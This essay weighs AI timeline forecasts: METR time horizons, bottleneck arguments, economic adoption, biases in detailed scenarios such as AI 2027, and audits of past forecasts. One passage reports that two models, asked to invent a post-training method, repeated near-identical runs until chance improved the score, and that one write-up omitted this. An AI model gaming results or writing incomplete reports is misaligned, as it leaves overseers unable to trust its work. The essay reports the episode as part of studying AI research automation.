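The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. The same training method may therefore have sped up each company's progress once, with the change coming later at Anthropic.

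METR's figure of 1.4 for all companies together fits this account, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice its old level, whereas feedback from AI research should push it higher. A year of noisy scores isn't yet enough to tell which is happening.

A similar dispute followed on 24 November, when METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks METR should have considered it.

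### From AI research to other work

Even if AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR thinks, that speedup won't necessarily lead to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field is one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a slower path usually dispute that step, because other fields may need data that AI research can't supply. As Tadepalli says, METR's report has no bearing on this disagreement.

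Internal company data suggest that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for real research tasks with horizons projected from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

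### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more compute and organisational investment.

DeepMind's recovery is a problem for the view that AI-assisted research now decides who leads. Tadepalli had dismissed DeepMind as a contender, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to pull ahead with the help of better internal models. By late November, DeepMind's newest models were competitive again, even though its results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like those METR described at Anthropic. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

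In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true if the change came after the data in the October report, or if AI helped a lot without raising the overall pace. The October report deserves more weight for now because it included measurements.

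## What the models leave out

The seven projections, from von Foerster's curve to the AI Futures Model, each use only a handful of quantities. The table lists each projection's main omission and the direction of its error so far.

| Projection | Quantities kept | Main omission | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population | People choosing to have smaller families | Too fast: over three times the real population by 2020 |
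| Moravec and Kurzweil, 1988–2005 | Computing per dollar, computing power of the brain | Training, and growth in spending | Mixed: Moravec's hardware came on time, Kurzweil's is late |
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute required, algorithmic progress, price of compute, spending | Compute used after training, AI's help with research | Too slow: effective compute grew about 11-fold a year, against 3.6-fold expected |
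| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute, share of tasks AI can do | Longer training runs | Too slow: about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold expected |
| METR, 2025 | Time horizon | Causes of the trend, messier work | Too slow: the leading horizon is about three times the main extrapolation |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Time horizon, AI's effect on research | Limited compute for experiments | Too fast: events moved at 65–75% of the story's pace |
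| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Time horizon, research taste, labour, compute | Hardware research, the wider economy, deliberate slowdowns | Probably too slow: under a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's figures imply |

Four of the seven projections have been too slow and two too fast. The four all cover the same few years of the AI boom, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The omissions also didn't cause every error. Von Foerster's error came from what he left out, but Cotra's came mostly from a rate of algorithmic progress that she included but set too low.

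### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Critics most often complain that forecasters leave out bottlenecks. Suppose a job takes one hour, and AI speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor of *s*. The rest takes as long as before, so the job now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* hours. The overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI does 80% of a one-hour job ten times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the other 20% still takes 12 minutes, so the whole job can't go more than five times as fast.

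In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) applied this to the takeoff in *AI 2027*, where AI speeds up research fivefold at first and eventually 2,000-fold. By the formula, a 2,000-fold gain is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up takes no more than 0.05% of the original time, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. Newman expected some parts of AI research to lag far enough behind the others to keep the overall gain well below 2,000-fold.

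One of the scenario's authors replied, in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that the forecast already accounted for bottlenecks. Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "superhuman AI researcher". Newman had assumed that such an AI does what people with that job title do, which would leave other parts of the work to humans. The scenario's authors meant something broader, so an AI that reaches the milestone has already got past the slow steps. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's Law would limit progress after each milestone, but thought the milestones might take longer to reach.

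The objection is stronger when a milestone means beating people at every step, because its date then depends on the hardest step, and time horizons measured on tidy coding tasks are poor evidence about that step. The scenario's author also accepted a related criticism, that people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and that the forecast probably has the same bias if it was made by something like planning.

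Ordinary software development is one place to measure how much slow steps matter. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

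| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, in this case AI-written work and human effort. Suppose, for illustration, that the two count equally at some stage, and that *A* and *H* are their amounts compared with the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

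output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

With unlimited AI work, the first term vanishes and output rises by only 26%. When the elasticity is 0.5, every exponent is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, under which output can at most double. The bottleneck in software has therefore been tighter than Amdahl's law alone would suggest.

These figures may not apply to AI companies. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code behind AI research and doesn't need customers. Managers can also ease a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But pull requests also rose a lot in the GitHub data, where the shortfall appeared at a later stage.

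### Can AI do the research itself?

The slow steps in AI research might be having ideas and judging results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for Epoch AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method of improving a model after its main training. They compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers that neither AI had seen.

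Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain when scored generously, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up didn't mention this. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still failed to match it. They didn't need to invent anything, so carrying out an idea must also be difficult for them. The misleading write-ups create another bottleneck because a person has to check every result.

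But one human method is a small sample, and AI can quickly get better at the slow steps. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his job over to AI, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger collection of the organisation's real work. The tasks were different, so this isn't a clean measure of progress, but the improvement is large for eight months.

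AI companies describe more automation than these tests suggest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says people make less than 10% of its decisions about research direction. Amdahl's formula requires a share of time, so this share of decisions can't be used in it. The few decisions left to people may be the ones that delay the rest of the work. METR (2026) also warned in July that reports of AI's contributions to research are more likely to cover successes than failures.

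### How fast AI spreads through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Electricity, for example, took decades to measurably raise productivity. Sarma and colleagues class them as "economic skeptics", who may accept an early date for AGI but expect regulation, robotics, reorganisation and public opposition to delay its effects.

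The delay could be very long. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the automation of all jobs was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the time it takes to put AI to use, and part probably comes from the wording, since people give very different answers when similar questions are phrased differently.

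People who expect a faster change cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months, but this is weak evidence because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. A stronger argument is that advanced AI could do much of the reorganising itself by learning each workplace's habits on the job. Past technologies couldn't do this, so if AI can, their history is a poor guide.

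Prices are also falling fast. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that the compute for a fixed piece of AI work gets at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if the best AI stopped improving, far more people would be able to afford what it can do now.

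Slow adoption wouldn't directly delay most of the milestones in the table, because they concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A superhuman AI researcher, for example, could work inside a single company. Leaving out adoption matters more for Cotra's forecast, because she defined her target by its effect on the economy but calculated only the date when somebody could afford to train it.

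### Is the disagreement really about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over AI's future is less technical than it looks. In their view, anyone who expects AGI to transform society must assume that machines can be intelligent, that long-run history is a reliable guide, and that innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They argue that none of these assumptions can be proven scientifically. As a warning, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who used the growth of coal mining to predict in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

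Fisher and Severini's strongest evidence is an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, as each new idea takes more work to find. Whether AI can do research fast enough to make up for this depends on the quantity *r* from the AI Futures Project's work. Estimates of *r* are very rough, so for now Fisher and Severini are right that the answer depends on judgement.

The argument works better against Kurzweil than against METR, because Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, whereas METR's extrapolation only requires a trend to last a few more years. Expecting a trend to level off is also an assumption. Fisher and Severini describe a 2005 forecast by Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers S-shaped curves, that internet use would settle at around 72%. In the United States, it is now about 92%.

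### GATE puts investors into the model

Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly, because AI developers would have less revenue to spend on chips. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, GATE, includes this effect.

In GATE, effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and investors put some of that output into chips and research, which raises effective compute again. GATE calculates this spending from what investors stand to gain, whereas Cotra chose a spending path in advance. Building too much at once costs extra, so investors spread their spending over time.

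GATE's result depends heavily on the compute needed for full automation, the same unknown threshold as in Cotra's and Davidson's models. In GATE, the threshold also affects how much investors are willing to spend. If they are confident that AI will soon do most paid work, huge investments make sense now, and the same technology arrives earlier than it would if they had doubts.

Growth also depends on how well automated work can substitute for work that isn't automated. If AI does 90% of all tasks in unlimited quantities, and each task counts equally, a simplified calculation with the formula from the software example gives the following increases in output.

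| Elasticity | People stay in their old tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 2.2-fold | 22-fold |

The largest figure is about 45 times the smallest, though AI's abilities are the same in all four cases. Adding the economy to a model therefore doesn't make its forecast more certain, because it introduces several new parameters whose values can't be found by measuring AI.

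### Governments, pauses and the effects of forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic said that their forecast for *AI 2027* assumes no slowdown by governments or companies, no major supply chain disruption and no large catastrophe. The November 2026 revision also leaves out deliberate slowdowns. Forecasting this way is reasonable, but an estimate of when AGI will arrive must also include the chance of a slowdown.

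A pause may delay AGI by less than its own length. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If a one-year pause stopped only the work on algorithms, effective compute would end the year at a third of its projected level. Making up the difference at the old pace would take log 3 / log 11.25 years, or about five and a half months. If investment also stopped growing, effective compute would be 7.5 times lower than projected, and the delay would be ten months. Either delay would be shorter if researchers came back with a year's worth of untested ideas.

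Forecasts can also change the outcome, because people act on them. Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips became a target for the whole industry, since any company that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Fisher and Severini worry that the same could happen with AGI, because companies and countries that think it is inevitable will race to build it first. A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, if it frightens governments into restricting AI.

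Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios that leave out how people react to AI, mainly those in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance. These scenarios include feedback that makes the harm worse, but none that limits it. Jedlička suggests that people who expect very powerful AI might cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it, just as customers in a bank run can make a bank fail by believing it will, whatever the state of its finances.

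This is a serious objection, since von Foerster's curve failed because it left out this kind of feedback. But society could also react to AI by speeding it up, for example if each country fears that another will get there first. Jedlička describes ways the future might branch but doesn't estimate how likely each branch is, so the argument supports a wider range of dates rather than a later date. *AI 2027* also takes politics into account, as its two endings depend on a committee's vote.

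### Omissions that made forecasts too slow

Investment is the clearest example of a factor that sped up AI progress and that forecasters left out or underestimated. During the AI boom of the 1980s, the most ambitious project received about $500 million over a decade. By 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, four technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Nothing in AI's earlier booms suggested that spending would reach that scale. This spending isn't independent evidence that AGI is close, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly out of fear of their rivals.

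New methods have had a similar effect. Cotra's model, for example, does not account for reasoning models. Improvements in the software around a model can also matter. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster who had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 now expects it to be considerably faster, partly because fairly simple changes to this software could make AI much more useful.

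Adding a missing bottleneck can make a forecast worse if the forecaster leaves out the ways around it. For example, one study estimates that language models will use up the public supply of high-quality human writing between 2026 and 2032, so a careful modeller might have projected slower progress as text ran short. But developers can also train AI on data it generates by attempting tasks, and Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

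### When an omission counts against a forecast

Every model leaves things out, so an omission alone doesn't show whether a forecast is good or bad. A critic who wants to change the forecast date has to say whether the omission makes it too early or too late, and preferably by how much. Newman's argument did this by implying a specific limit on the speed of research, so other people could check it and find where it went wrong.

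The critic also has to show that the omitted factor will change. AI's time horizon kept doubling from 2019 to 2025 even though researchers had to wait for experiments and check the results themselves. A projection that extends this trend already includes these delays, as long as they don't get worse. Von Foerster's curve likewise reflected the birth rates of the previous two thousand years, and it failed because birth rates changed.

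Two of the factors behind METR's trend are likely to change. Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever, which will slow progress at some point. AI is also doing more of the research than it did in 2019, which should speed progress up. A forecaster who can't tell which effect is stronger should widen the range of likely dates but keep the same midpoint.

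## Whether a single detailed story misleads its readers

*AI 2027* includes much of what simplified projections of AI progress leave out, such as the theft of an AI model and a committee vote, and gives each event a date. These details help readers picture what rapid progress would mean in practice. They also make the whole story less likely to come true, although experiments suggest that readers often judge a more detailed story to be more likely.

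### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The conjunction rule of probability is that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. For example, an earthquake that causes a flood can't be more likely than a flood, because every future with such an earthquake also has a flood.

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is

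0.8^10 = 0.107

or about 11%. At 90% a step it is 35%. A writer can pick the likelier branch at every fork and still end up with a story that probably won't happen.

Sceptics can misuse this calculation by judging every step from today's standpoint, which usually makes the result too low. Early steps often make later ones more likely, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already automated a company's coding, for example, rapid progress in the following months is less surprising than it looks from today. With 80% for each of the first five steps and 95% for each of the last five, the story's chance rises to 25%.

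### Adding a cause raises the estimate

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul for *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the classic study of this error. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

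The table gives the results for this question and two others. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

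The flood question went to 245 students, not the forecasters. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each person saw only one version of the diplomatic question, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

People might also use "probable" loosely, to mean that something fits the description. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When another group was asked which of the two they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, which could never be the better bet. Loose use of the word may therefore explain part of the error, but not most of it.

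People make this error more often when the details explain each other, as the events in a good plot do. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. Expertise didn't help much. In 91% of direct comparisons, practising physicians ranked a common symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

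When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one, even though the second group includes the first. Only 25% made this error when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

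Readers of an AI scenario can imagine 100 futures that start from today and ask in how many of them an AI company automates all its coding by the end of 2027, and then in how many of those China has also stolen the company's best model.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. Tversky and Kahneman chose questions that would produce mistakes, as they acknowledge, so their results don't show how common the mistakes are in ordinary life. Their scenarios were also only a sentence long and described very unlikely events. A probability of 40% can't triple the way one of 0.14% can, so a long story about AI must have a proportionally smaller effect on someone who already takes AGI seriously.

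### Imagining more futures can also backfire

An obvious way to try to counter the influence of one vivid story is to imagine several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with some of the experts whose political forecasts he had been collecting, as Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. One question was whether Canada would break up, a possibility raised by Quebec's separatist movement.

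When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the future into many branches, each with a different combination of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The total was 2.09 among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. Those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were less affected.

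Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't remove the distortion. An expert might start with a 25% chance that Canada breaks up and a 75% chance that it doesn't. After considering five ways it might break up, she gives each of them 15%, or 75% altogether, and raises the chance of no break-up to 83%. The total is 1.58. Dividing everything by 1.58 leaves a 47% chance of a break-up, nearly double her original estimate, because the outcome she split into more scenarios grew more. In Tetlock's exercise, foxes who rescaled their answers ended up no more accurate than hedgehogs.

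The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Mind Wide Open* that the same research included a second exercise, on Japan's economy, and that foxes who specialised in the topic made the worst errors. Experts had raised their estimates for events that then didn't happen.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the faulty totals, because probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens. A method that makes change look more likely will score badly whenever things stay the same, and two topics are too few to show how often they do. If Canada had broken up, the exercise might have looked like a success.

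Tversky and Kahneman's result implies that a single story about AI can make one path look too likely, while Tetlock's implies that a set of stories can make every unusual future look too likely at once. Someone who reads scenarios about an AI takeover, an economic boom and a collapse in investment may assign a high probability to each and almost none to less dramatic outcomes.

### What a story can do that a curve can't

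Eli Lifland told AXRP that his group wrote *AI 2027* because it didn't know of any good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. Playing events through exposes assumptions that a general statement can hide. Someone can write that "AI will automate research and the government will respond" without deciding who in the government finds out, how soon, or what powers they have. A writer who fills in each month has to make those choices, and a reader who knows how governments work can object to a particular one.

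A detailed story can also be checked early. A forecast of AGI "around 2030" can't be proved wrong before then, but *AI 2027* made enough claims about 2025 for its authors to grade it within a year.

A detailed story is also useful for testing a policy. Suppose a government plans to inspect AI companies once a year. In *AI 2027*, a company goes from automating its coding in March to superintelligence by the end of the year, so inspectors would visit about once in that time, which is too seldom. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

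A story needn't be likely to help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. They add that plans made for harder cases are often useful in easier ones. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

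A low probability for the story doesn't imply a low probability for its ending, either. Take the ten-step story again, and suppose that its outcome depends on only three of the steps. The other seven settle matters such as which company leads and who steals what. If those details don't affect the three steps that matter, the outcome has a probability of

0.8^3 = 0.512

or 51%, although the full story still has only an 11% chance. *AI 2027* would be wrong as a story if nobody stole OpenBrain's model, but the company could automate its research anyway.

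Tversky and Kahneman describe a related bias, in which people tend to favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. So a reader may give too much weight to the path in *AI 2027* and, after finding a flaw in it, too little to other routes to the same result.

The many-paths argument is correct, but an author can also use it to defend a bad forecast by claiming that any detail that turns out wrong was never essential. Authors could prevent this by stating in advance which steps the outcome depends on. The outcome in *AI 2027* clearly depends on AI accelerating research, and if that didn't happen, it would count heavily against the story.

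### How a year in a title became a forecast

Press coverage in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model on 31 December, shows readers taking a story's details for a forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to the article, he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

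The group had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the story came out. The Independent quoted him as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a clarification that named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The group said their articles had confused modes with medians and attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed results with Lifland's settings by default, which put the automated coder about two years later than Kokotajlo's own median. The group had labelled the settings as Lifland's, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

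The newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but his median for AGI had moved by only two to three years. An article that describes a shift from 2027 to the early 2030s makes the change look considerably larger.

The group could have prevented some of this by putting its medians next to the title. A story has to be set in some year, and readers will assume the author expects it then. The misunderstanding also made later news harder to follow. In November, when the group moved its forecasts to 2027, anyone who remembered the January headlines could have concluded that it was returning to its original forecast, although its timelines were longer than that when it published the story.

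### Several scenarios and no probabilities

Governments often avoid the problem of a single date by publishing several contrasting futures. GO-Science, the British government's science office, described five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, most harms contained |
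| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, weak security |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, severe risks from AI with the wrong goals |

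The method dates from an earlier set of scenarios, which GO-Science made in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties, such as AI's abilities and international cooperation, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The team removed the ones that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty.

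The International AI Safety Report 2026 presents four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are simpler than the British set because they differ mainly in the pace of progress. The British set also shows how the same level of AI could lead to very different economies, which matters more to a department responsible for jobs or benefits.

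Neither set encourages readers to fix on one year or one plot. A planner can look for policies that work in every scenario without estimating how likely each one is. The GO-Science scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change. That is harder with *AI 2027*, because the American government's decisions are part of the plot, and if a reader changes one, the later events may no longer follow.

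A policy that helps in only one scenario is hard to judge without knowing how likely that scenario is. For example, a safeguard that cost £1 billion, prevented £5 billion of damage in Take-Off, and did nothing in the other four scenarios would be worth buying only if Take-Off had more than a 20% chance. GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, so its scenarios aren't enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

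Readers may treat the five scenarios as equally likely, which would give Take-Off a 20% chance. Nothing supports that figure, since the experts who voted on the original set were looking for variety. GO-Science makes this mistake easier when it writes of "rapid and extensive adoption in most futures", because the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't show how likely it is. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI would reach roughly Take-Off's level of ability before 2028. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but a planner can at least compare them with the 20% chance at which the safeguard pays for itself.

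GO-Science argues, correctly, that calculating probabilities can't remove this kind of uncertainty. But a planner who buys the safeguard, or decides not to, still acts as if the chance were above or below 20%. A probability alone isn't enough either. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend forecasting what would happen under different decisions, such as how the expected date of AGI would move under a different investment policy.

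Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that combines scenario planning with explicit probabilities. The British scenarios would need some rearranging first, because GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 1, so forecasters couldn't use the total to check for the error that Tetlock's experts made. The three levels of ability in the table don't overlap, so forecasters could assign probabilities to those instead. They should probably do this before reading the narratives, since Tetlock's experts gave consistent answers until they started to imagine the details.

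## How long-range technology and AI forecasts have scored

Several researchers have graded old technology forecasts and found hit rates from 3% to 76%, with much of the spread due to differences in how they graded. AI forecasts are harder to score because most of the important dates are still in the future, but on recent short-term questions, nearly every group expected slower progress than occurred.

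### Why one audit finds 35% and another 76%

Open Philanthropy commissioned an audit of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 gradable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could determine the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435, 152 (35%) were correct. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have been correct 21% of the time.

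Forecasts that extended quantitative trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. The forecasts for each method come from only a few documents, so these figures may not show that trend extrapolation is more accurate. One NASA report got 19 of its 28 forecasts right, and without it the trend forecasts score 37%, about the same as the models. Almost all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general.

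The hit rate was about the same however far ahead the forecasts looked, at 34% for ten years and 36% beyond twenty. Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but could measure this only for the 236 forecasts of events that had happened. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the most overoptimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the audit for Open Philanthropy, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The grading treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990 counted as a miss, because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The actual figure for 1990 was 58.5%, so most people would call the forecast nearly right. Muehlhauser also finds the 21% baseline unconvincing. Some of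 the forecasts, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, do not name an event whose date anyone could guess.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more lenient scoring rule. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate 81 forecasts about 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts came from five authors of the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had tested a complete working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

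Under this rule, a forecast is still a hit if the technology arrives ten years early, whereas Mullins would usually have marked it wrong. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts too vague to judge. The score rises to 89% if a forecast only has to name a field that has made significant progress and still attracts research. By contrast, an earlier audit they cite found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were right under the 30% rule.

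Neither audit counts technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, because they think missing a technology is as serious a failure as forecasting one that never appears.

The audits' results are more consistent on which technologies are predictable. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright (2002) examined a set of 1967 forecasts for 2000 and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. He attributes the success in computing and communication to a trend already visible in 1967, as computers steadily became cheaper and more capable. This is encouraging for forecasts of compute, but it doesn't help predict how much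 compute AGI needs, because there is no trend in that to extend.

### Two readings of the futurists' record

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to grade people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose three science fiction writers and had Arb Research, a small research group, search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. For *Futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of them had made predictions that were too vague, too few or too distant to score, but he gave percentages for three of the futurists.

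| Forecaster | Graded by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | 47% |
| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | 44% |
| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |

Arb's percentages leave out ambiguous predictions. Counting those as wrong would lower Asimov's score to 35% and Clarke's to 40%, still far above anyone on Luu's list.

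The choice of people and the grading each explain some of the gap. Luu worked from a list on Wikipedia and gave Kurzweil 7%, while Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions 42% for 2009 and 24% for 2019. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's essay, also disputes how he evaluates track records.

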